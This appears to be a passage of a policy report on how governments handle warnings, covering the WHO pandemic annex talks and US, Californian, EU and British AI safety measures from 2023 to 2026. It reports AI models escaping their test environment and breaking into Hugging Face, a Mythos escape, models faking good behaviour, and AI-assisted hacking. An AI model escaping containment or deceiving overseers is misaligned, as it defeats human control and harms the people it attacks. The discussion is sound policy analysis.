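African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and data, and want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before they get access. The European Union proposes to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules. The EU and other rich countries object that full contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the science and drive companies to avoid the system (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Pakistan's delegate answered that countries share quickly "when they can see what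 comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

In May 2026 WHO members gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. They met again in November and, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), still aim to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency. One of the treaty's architects has warned that the talks may lose momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Some delegations see no reason to hurry, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Their caution is reasonable, since a bad agreement would last for decades, but the treaty's supporters have already missed the period when every government remembered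 the shortages.

### How much of this is hindsight?

The monitoring board's warning looks prophetic because Covid-19 appeared within four months. There have been five generally recognised pandemics of flu or coronavirus since 1918, or roughly one chance in 20 each year, so a warning published on a random date would have about a 1 in 60 chance of being followed by a pandemic within four months. If the board had published the same warning in 2010, the next pandemic would have come nearly a decade later, and critics might have grouped the warning with the swine flu scares.

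Officials also hear about far more outbreaks than pandemics. WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018, about one every two days, and none became a pandemic. In hindsight, some warnings before 2020 were specific. A British virologist warned in 2003 that SARS or something like it might return, and WHO's lists of priority diseases in 2017 and 2018 included coronaviruses. But those lists also included Ebola and Zika, and nobody could have known which disease would cause the next pandemic.

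Still, an official could justify preparing without knowing when a pandemic would come. A 1 in 20 chance each year is the same 5% danger that was enough for the four-year official in the worked example to act. Laboratories, protective equipment and contact tracers work against many diseases, so preparing them doesn't depend on guessing the virus. In hindsight, Britain's planning around flu was excusable, but leaving the actions from its own coronavirus exercise unassigned was not.

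Unlike the pandemic warnings, some AI warnings come with a date, such as Christiano's forecast of three years. Having a date may help them get officials' time, as no-deal Brexit did in 2019.

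## What governments did with AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. It was the first AI warning from the industry's own leaders to reach most governments. The statement gave no timeframe and proposed no measure, so even officials who fully believed it had no specific proposal to vote for or sign.

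Over the next three and a half years, AI companies made promises, presidents and governors issued orders, and California and New York passed laws on the most capable models. The US Congress did not. In September 2026, eight weeks before an election, several senators thought they were close to a bill, so that month is a good test of how much the election calendar matters.

### From the extinction statement to the first state laws

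On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026 without such an attack, though his warning was about how many people could carry one out.

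The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan for a licensing body in September 2023. Congress did not adopt it.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies, at the White House | Promised outside testing and other precautions | At once |
| October 2023 | President Biden | Ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Early 2024; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
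| September 2024 | California's governor | Vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill | Never |
| September 2025 | California's governor | Signed SB 53, on transparency | January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor | Signed the RAISE Act, on safety plans and incident reports | January 2027 |
| July 2026 | European Union | Postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
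| September 2026 | California's governor | Signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside checks | January 2028 and January 2029 |
| September 2026 | President Trump and AI companies | Signed a voluntary accord | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if it caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and ignored the risks of their uses.

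A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The biggest companies already published such frameworks, which probably helps explain why the law could take effect within about three months.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, but no one has had to comply with it yet.

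The European Union was due to start applying many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, in August 2026. An amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, six days before the start date. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. These rules mostly concern harms that AI already causes, so the delay is weak evidence of how Europe treats warnings about loss of control, but it shows that a law already in force can fall behind its timetable.

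### Three weeks in September 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In early August, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued the warning of extinction on 8 September. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Solender reports that current employees backed the warning. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years. On 12 September Amodei published the essay urging companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk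 agreed within hours.

OpenAI had begun its own campaign on 9 September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the company emailed congressional offices asking them to pass "foundational" safety legislation at once. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the moment called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He also promised support for some state laws, for industry-written standards, and for global standards even if they slowed the technology.

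The most promising effort in Congress was the talks between the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs the commerce committee, so they had more power than most to advance a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the three might introduce one the following week. People familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, and that the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterms.

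That account came from people close to the negotiations, who had reason to sound hopeful. By 15 September, Thune was saying only that they would see whether the bill got "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

President Trump had written the day before that fears of AI taking over the world were a "hoax", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves and that emergency legislation would cause the United States to lose the race with China.

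On 16 September the Republican senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let companies shut down their AI systems. Under that procedure a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. Kennedy thought nothing else was feasible. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote his view that a broader AI bill would be impossible, "certainly, before the midterms; likely, during the lame duck".

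On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, so the committee could not debate and amend it until after the election. The same day Trump, who had called the danger a hoax fifteen days earlier, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with several AI companies. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments.

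### Did the election calendar decide the outcome?

The House had four sitting days left and would not return until after the election. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, cited the tight timeline and said he saw no solution coming to a vote. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027.

But Congress partly sets its own calendar. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. The recess went ahead. Johnson planned to use some of the four days for a bill on data centres, so there was floor time for a narrow measure the leadership wanted.

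Congress has also passed a much larger measure close to an election. The Treasury proposed a $700 billion bank rescue on 20 September 2008, and President Bush signed it on 3 October, a month before the election. Large banks were failing at the time, and Bush was asking for the law. In September 2026 the AI harm was a forecast, and the president was calling it a hoax.

Congress also did not act when it had plenty of time. The extinction statement came 17 months before the next federal election. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House framework in June 2026, five months before the midterms. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems a year before Coxon resigned. If lack of time had been the main obstacle, at least one of these proposals should have reached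 a vote earlier.

The weeks after the election are a further test of how much the calendar was to blame for the failure in September, because members had time to legislate again. By 4 December they had published stronger bills but had not passed one. Congress could still finish other business. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to a photograph caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A few weeks of the session remain, and if the Cruz and Klobuchar bill passes in them, the calendar will deserve more of the blame than it seems to now.

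An election can also affect a negotiation by changing who will hold power. Suppose a Democratic senator valued the bill on offer in September at 6, and the bill the party could write after winning a majority at 10. Waiting would be better only if the later bill had more than a 60% chance of becoming law, which is a lot to expect while Trump can veto it. But if the September bill would have overridden stricter state laws, the senator might have valued it at less than zero, making waiting better at any odds. Republicans who expected to lose had an incentive to settle early.

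#### The president and his party

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November. An AI law should now be easier to pass if Republican control was the obstacle, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump remains in office until January 2029.

Not all Republicans agreed with the president. Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI. Mike Rogers, the party's candidate in a close Senate race in Michigan, wrote on the day of Trump's "hoax" post that the country must slow AI development (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Thom Tillis, a Republican senator whose retirement may have freed him to contradict the president, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to lead on regulation.

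Trump's opposition mattered more than party affiliation. A senator who expects a veto has less reason to push for a compromise, and a Speaker who needs the president's goodwill has less reason to hold a vote. Trump seems to have objected specifically to legislation, since the accord followed so quickly. The accord let him take credit for acting before the election without asking Republicans to vote for regulation.

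#### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about the remedy

Some lawmakers did doubt the evidence. Johnson said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and the senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong had no reason to please a Republican leader. But Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported several new efforts across party lines within a week of the warnings.

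In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans thought the country should set safety guardrails for AI.

The harder disagreement was over whether a federal law should override state AI laws. The House framework, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The override alienated some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, and she wanted independent testing.

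This dispute predated the September calendar. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The proposals also differed on whether Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security should lead. Coxon's warning had made members more willing to act, but it gave them no way to settle these questions, and four days was too little time to do so from scratch.

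#### Campaign money and lobbying

The AI industry spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through two networks of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) with opposing views on regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic forbade the use of its donations on elections.

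AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, about one in seven of those up for election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

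Bores's loss is poor evidence that voters punish support for AI regulation, because he had almost twice as much outside money on his side and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Other politicians could still easily conclude that writing an AI safety law is dangerous. Colvin reports that candidates in many local races avoided the subject, partly because some feared the kind of spending that Bores had faced.

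The November results should have reduced that fear. Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the vote, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White's count combines two industries, and Democrats were winning across the country anyway, so it cannot show that the money lost anyone votes.

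OpenAI asked Congress to act, so the lobbying was not simply an industry trying to block a law. But a single national standard would also suit a company that has to comply with several state ones. The industry probably had more influence on what went into the bills, especially the clauses overriding state laws, than on whether Congress would vote on one at all.

Voters were more active on data centres than on any other AI question, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow found that opposition to data centres helped shape important races, and Bores told Colvin that the centres are where AI is first "meeting democracy". At a rally in another New York district, the crowd cheered a candidate's promise to ban them, but the speeches did not mention AI's wider risks. Higher electricity bills and nearby construction fall within a voter's horizon, as other people's smoke did for airline passengers.

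#### Committee turf

AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over it. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and House Democrat Ted Lieu privately suggested one to party leaders. Some members objected that it might take work away from existing committees, though Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support.

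Turf disputes explain the September failure less well than the other causes do. The Senate talks were between the majority leader and the chair of the committee that would handle the bill, so they could have succeeded without anyone giving up turf. The three main December bills all put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which suggests that members can settle turf disputes when they want to.

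The election calendar therefore seems to have played a limited role. It determined when the September talks ended and gave Democrats a reason to expect better terms later. But the president's opposition and the dispute over state laws predated the recess. They would probably have blocked a bill even if the House had stayed in session for another month, though one failed negotiation cannot prove this.

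### Which actions were quick

The speed of each response depended largely on how many people had to agree to it. For convenience, the table counts days from Coxon's warning on 8 September, though some of the work had begun earlier.

| Response | Who had to agree | Days after 8 September | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to speed up California's new safety law | The governor | 10 | Yes, on state agencies |
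| White House accord | The president and the companies | 21 | No |
| Federal AI task force announced | The president | 26 | Does not bind companies |
| Companies hire outside auditors | The companies | 114 (deadline) | No |
| Companies have minimum internal standards | The companies | 145 (deadline) | No |
| California's independent assessors | Legislature and governor | 480 (1 January 2028) | Yes |
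| California's register of AI auditors | Legislature and governor | 846 (1 January 2029) | Yes |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, a House proposal | Both houses of Congress and the president | About 660, if it became law the day the new Congress opens | Yes |

Trump announced the task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted a charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The FTC chairman's role may matter because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise about safety might count as deception.

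On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and set deadlines for the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for internal controls that would keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

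None of this needed a vote in Congress, and a company can presumably abandon it without breaking a law. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company has passed the voluntary review that the government introduced in August, because the government shared an outline with a handful of companies and did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to get them.

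California's laws have the opposite problem, as they will bind companies but take effect late. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up the register of auditors. The legislature had both bills ready when Coxon resigned, and Newsom had signed them by the next day, so Coxon's warning played no part in them. The two years of argument that followed the veto of SB 1047 mattered more. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which proposals are ready before the alarm.

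On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to begin sooner. Colvin says the law calls for independent oversight and kill switches, but LaCasse found no kill-switch requirement in either bill, so that requirement may come from the order. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a successor will have to carry out the laws and bear their costs. Newsom cannot run for governor again, but he is a possible presidential candidate in 2028 and so may still have voters to please. This may partly explain why he has become more willing to sign such laws since 2024.

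The late dates matter if the dangers are near. Amodei's forecast for a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet is March to September 2027. California's assessors need not be in place until three months after that September. The SAFE AI Act would come even later, although it would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills now before Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast their models improve. Such a limit would apply to every company at once, as Gan recommends based on a model of racing laboratories. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, three and a half years after Altman asked for licensing.

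None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The change removes the clause that had divided supporters of the June framework, but it may also lose the bills Republican votes. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version of the framework he led, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. An inquiry into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China took up hearings in both chambers in the first week of December, and it will compete with the bills for members' time.

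On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would set out principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Burnham indicated that a British AI bill should come after the international principles, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September. If the bill waits until the presidency ends, the government will have about a year and a half to pass it before the last possible election date. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept the compact. A weak text might still be useful, as the Vienna convention on ozone was.

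The new Congress will provide a better test of the rival explanations than September did. If it passes a law and Trump signs it, Republican control of Congress was probably the main obstacle. A veto would suggest that the president was more to blame. If the bills stall in the Senate again over state laws, with almost two years to go before the next federal election, the election calendar will seem much less important. The accord faces its first test on 31 December, the deadline for the companies to hire their auditors. A harder test will come the first time an auditor objects to a model that a company is ready to sell.

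## What people who warn advise, and how the advice holds up

People who brief officials about AI have seen many more reactions to warnings than researchers have recorded, but they disagree about what works. Most of their advice is untested, and much of it favours the adviser's own line of work. Campaigners and companies that write safety policies, for example, each tend to recommend what they already do.

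### State the whole danger and its date

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from mid-2026, argues that warnings fail because officials have barely heard them. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 contained the word "cyber" and one contained "takeover".

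The author also counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The author puts the doubling time at five and a half months, but if the handful was five people, the number took more than a year on average to double over the three and a half years it grew to 40. Only about three members were pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice.

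Plain speaking seems to work on some politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) describes briefings of British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February 2026, and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. In Washington, the Republican Dusty Johnson said a hearing on superintelligence had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

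Britain still has no AI bill, and these results are weaker than they look. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse, and they risk little by supporting a campaign.

The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation looks like better evidence, because others had resigned over similar fears. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million.

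Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's plainness may therefore have helped the post spread. The timing may have helped too, because public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. Lichtenberg adds that repetition can also spread a claim, whether or not it is true.

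After that, lack of awareness was no longer the main obstacle in Congress, but the September talks still failed, largely over the president's opposition and state laws. Menon and Zhang's experiment also gives little reason to think a nearer date raises support for a policy. Even the CeSIA post cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Its author concludes that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people, which is difficult when officials change jobs every few years.

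Plain warnings can also make the speaker less credible, especially when the speaker sells AI. Lawfare describes "criti-hype", in which a warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The head of CeSIA then heard ministers' staff ask whether it was just hype. People will probably be less suspicious of an adviser with nothing to sell.

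### Start from a harm the listener will face

Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests taking officials' lack of interest as given. Whittlestone, who works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends looking for measures that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal officials already have. For example, a government that prepares for AI-assisted attacks on power or water supplies protects itself against a threat that could arise within a year, and also becomes better at noticing more extreme dangers.

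This approach makes sense in the worked example. The two-year official facing a 2% yearly danger does nothing, because a measure that costs 10 would avert an expected loss of only 4. If the same measure also prevented ordinary cyberattacks that would have cost 7 during the term, the total benefit would be 11, and the official would act without believing anything new about AI.

Officials may, however, deal with the near harm and stop there. CeSIA's head found that Mythos made it easier to discuss cyberattacks with ministers' offices, but that the conversation did not go beyond that. Warnings about jobs carry the same risk. The approach works best when one measure addresses both the near harm and the later one. Better protection of model weights, for instance, makes theft harder now and may also make it harder for a future model to copy itself elsewhere.

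Officials who have heard only about the near-term harm may also drop the measure once that harm seems under control. CeSIA's head similarly argues that nobody can defend a recommendation once it becomes inconvenient if nobody understood the reason for it.

### Draft the law, then wait for a window

Whittlestone also advises writing blueprints for laws that cannot pass today. But Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, thinks we know too little about superintelligence to write specific rules for it. Leicht would first make governments better at understanding AI and at coping with the job losses and international tensions it may cause.

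Events in 2026 support the advice to have a draft ready. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now that the (AIS) Overton*, warned in July that the new openness to AI safety might not last, as it had not after the launch of ChatGPT. A draft and an alarming event were not enough to get a strong AI safety bill through Congress by early December.

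#### Will there be a warning shot?

Some people expect governments to act only after a warning shot, just as they tightened aviation rules after crashes. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for such an event. The event must be likely to happen and come early enough. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready.

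An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but investigators have not settled where COVID-19 came from, so they might never prove that AI helped make a virus. Governments would also want AI's help in finding a vaccine. Generals who saw AI win a battle would want more AI. The post concludes that no event may ever meet all the conditions.

That conclusion depends on how many incidents there will be. If an incident had a 70% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. With ten unrelated incidents, the chance that at least one met all eight would be about 45%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the 70% is invented and the conditions aren't fully independent. For example, people are more likely to blame AI for a vivid event.

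*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from August 2026, looks at past incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Neither event led to much action in Washington.

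After the Hugging Face break-in in July, officials pressed OpenAI for information. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked its chief executive for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. The post attributes this response partly to OpenAI itself telling people the event mattered, whereas Anthropic had described an earlier escape by Mythos deep in a 244-page document. The break-in was also technically more serious than that escape, so presentation does not fully explain the response.

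Other campaigners think politicians could be persuaded to act without a disaster. They argue that politicians could put off dealing with most past dangers because their own lives were not at stake, while loss of control of AI could kill them along with everyone else. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. If politicians came to believe that AI could kill them, the danger would fall within their decision horizons regardless of when they next faced election.

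The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the United States built one. The treaty to stop nuclear weapons spreading opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Leaders' personal danger did not make governments prepare for pandemics either, and COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care in April 2020. Politicians also have to believe the danger is real, and President Trump, who would be as exposed as anyone, called it a hoax.

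Waiting for a warning shot can fail even if one comes because, as Leicht points out, it may come too late for a state to build the capacity it needs. *Radical Optionality* recommends building that capacity now for the same reason.

### Change the horizon instead of the message

An adviser can also leave the warning as it is and ask for something that costs the listener little during the present term.

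#### Trigger commitments

Trigger commitments are the best-known method of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator names a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. It specifies the safeguards that any model with that ability must have, such as reliable refusals and security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. Testers check how close each new model is to having the ability, usually with tasks easier than the real one, so that the safeguards are required before the model becomes dangerous. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops releasing the model and, if necessary, stops developing it.

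Karnofsky's main argument is that people can agree on this without agreeing on when the dangerous ability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come can expect to pay for little more than tests.

The worked example supports this. Suppose the measure, which costs 10, has to be paid for only if a sign of danger appears. Suppose also that every loss comes after a sign, with enough time to act, and that half of the signs are false. If the danger is 5% a year, the official with a two-year horizon has about a 19.5% chance of having to pay. The expected cost is about 2, compared with an averted loss of 9.75. The official who would not pay 10 today should therefore agree to pay if a sign appears. So should a sceptic who puts the danger at 1% a year, because the expected cost falls along with the danger.

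Keeping the promise is harder. Once a sign appears, the loss has a 50% chance of happening, so paying 10 averts an expected loss of 50. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss saves itself an expected 5 by paying 10, so it would do better to break the promise. Karnofsky expected this problem, writing in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and that regulation would have to follow.

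Critics objected in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* after Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. One wrote that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, answered that the idea had always depended on government action, and that there was much less political will to slow AI than he had hoped.

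Deciding whether a trigger has gone off is also hard. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in testing for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

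People can also change a trigger after a model has met it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing triggers in 2020 would have included AI systems that deceive people or fake good behaviour, and that no pause followed when models later did such things. A useful trigger therefore needs a quick test and a judge who does not work for the developer.

The method has still spread widely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend the idea to countries. A critic objected that countries might race to the brink and then be unable to stop. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that trigger commitments reduce the need for prediction but don't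 remove it, and that they demand more of governments, which still have to respond.

#### Delayed start dates

Lawmakers can vote now for a duty that begins after the next election, as they did with birth-date bans on tobacco and with carbon budgets. The delay makes the vote less politically risky for them and gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to repeal the law.

Delaying a law's start date also uses up lead time. If the yearly chance of a loss is 10% and a law takes effect after two years, only about 30% of the risk in the first three years falls after that date. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by starting cheap duties such as reporting at once and delaying only the expensive ones.

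#### Independent bodies

An independent body can keep reminding a government of a warning after the officials who first heard it have left. Britain's Climate Change Committee does this for emissions. A similar committee for AI would need its own budget, legal access to unreleased models and a statute requiring ministers to respond to its findings. It would also have to report every few months. Without a statute, a new administration could redirect it, as one did with the US AI Safety Institute.

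Such a body could still fail. The companies it examines hold much of the information it needs, and they may hire away its best staff. It could also prepare for the wrong danger, as British pandemic planners did.

#### Duties to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban on a model, but argue that it is also a reason to require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They propose 15 aims for rules of this second kind. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine, while Britain and the United States each met only one, by setting up a government AI institute.

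These duties suit short horizons because they cost little and produce results within a term. Casper and colleagues also expect them to change what companies do. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the record can help an opponent in court. If the law requires the record, and courts can compare one developer's precautions with another's, careful companies have an advantage.

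A duty to report can replace action. Presidents from Johnson to Carter answered warnings about carbon dioxide by ordering studies. A reporting rule is less likely to end the same way if it states in advance which findings will require someone to act.

### Hold strong warnings until the evidence is stronger

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the economy over decades. If they are right, societies will have time to learn from smaller failures, and people who now warn of a catastrophe by a particular date will lose credibility for no benefit. The 1976 swine flu programme shows how damaging an unnecessary response can be.

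Whether it is wise to wait for more research depends largely on how soon the harm could come. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, a year of research would settle the question, and a measure costing 10 would prevent a loss of 100. Waiting has an even chance of saving the 10, which is worth 5, but it leaves everyone unprotected for a year. If the danger, when real, has a 5% chance of causing the loss each year, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5, so waiting is better. At 20%, the expected loss is 10, so acting now is better. The break-even is 10% a year, or 5% if the research has only an even chance of settling the question.

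It is therefore reasonable for people who expect slow change to ask for more evidence, and for those who expect a takeover within three years to refuse to wait for it. Evidence may also fail to arrive in time. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. A series of harmless AI releases could mislead people in the same way.

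Experts who keep quiet also leave officials to guess what they think. They can better protect their credibility by giving the warning now, with a probability and a statement of how weak the evidence is. In the experiments on salting roads, people made better decisions when they saw the probability of a freeze.

### One warning for four listeners

An honest adviser can change the example and the request to suit the listener while keeping the facts the same. Imagine four letters sent in mid-September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned. Each of them contains this paragraph:

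In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and says Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Spread evenly over the decade, that is at least 1% a year. This is one expert's judgement, and others think the risk is much lower or that nobody can estimate it.

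The rest of each letter differs.

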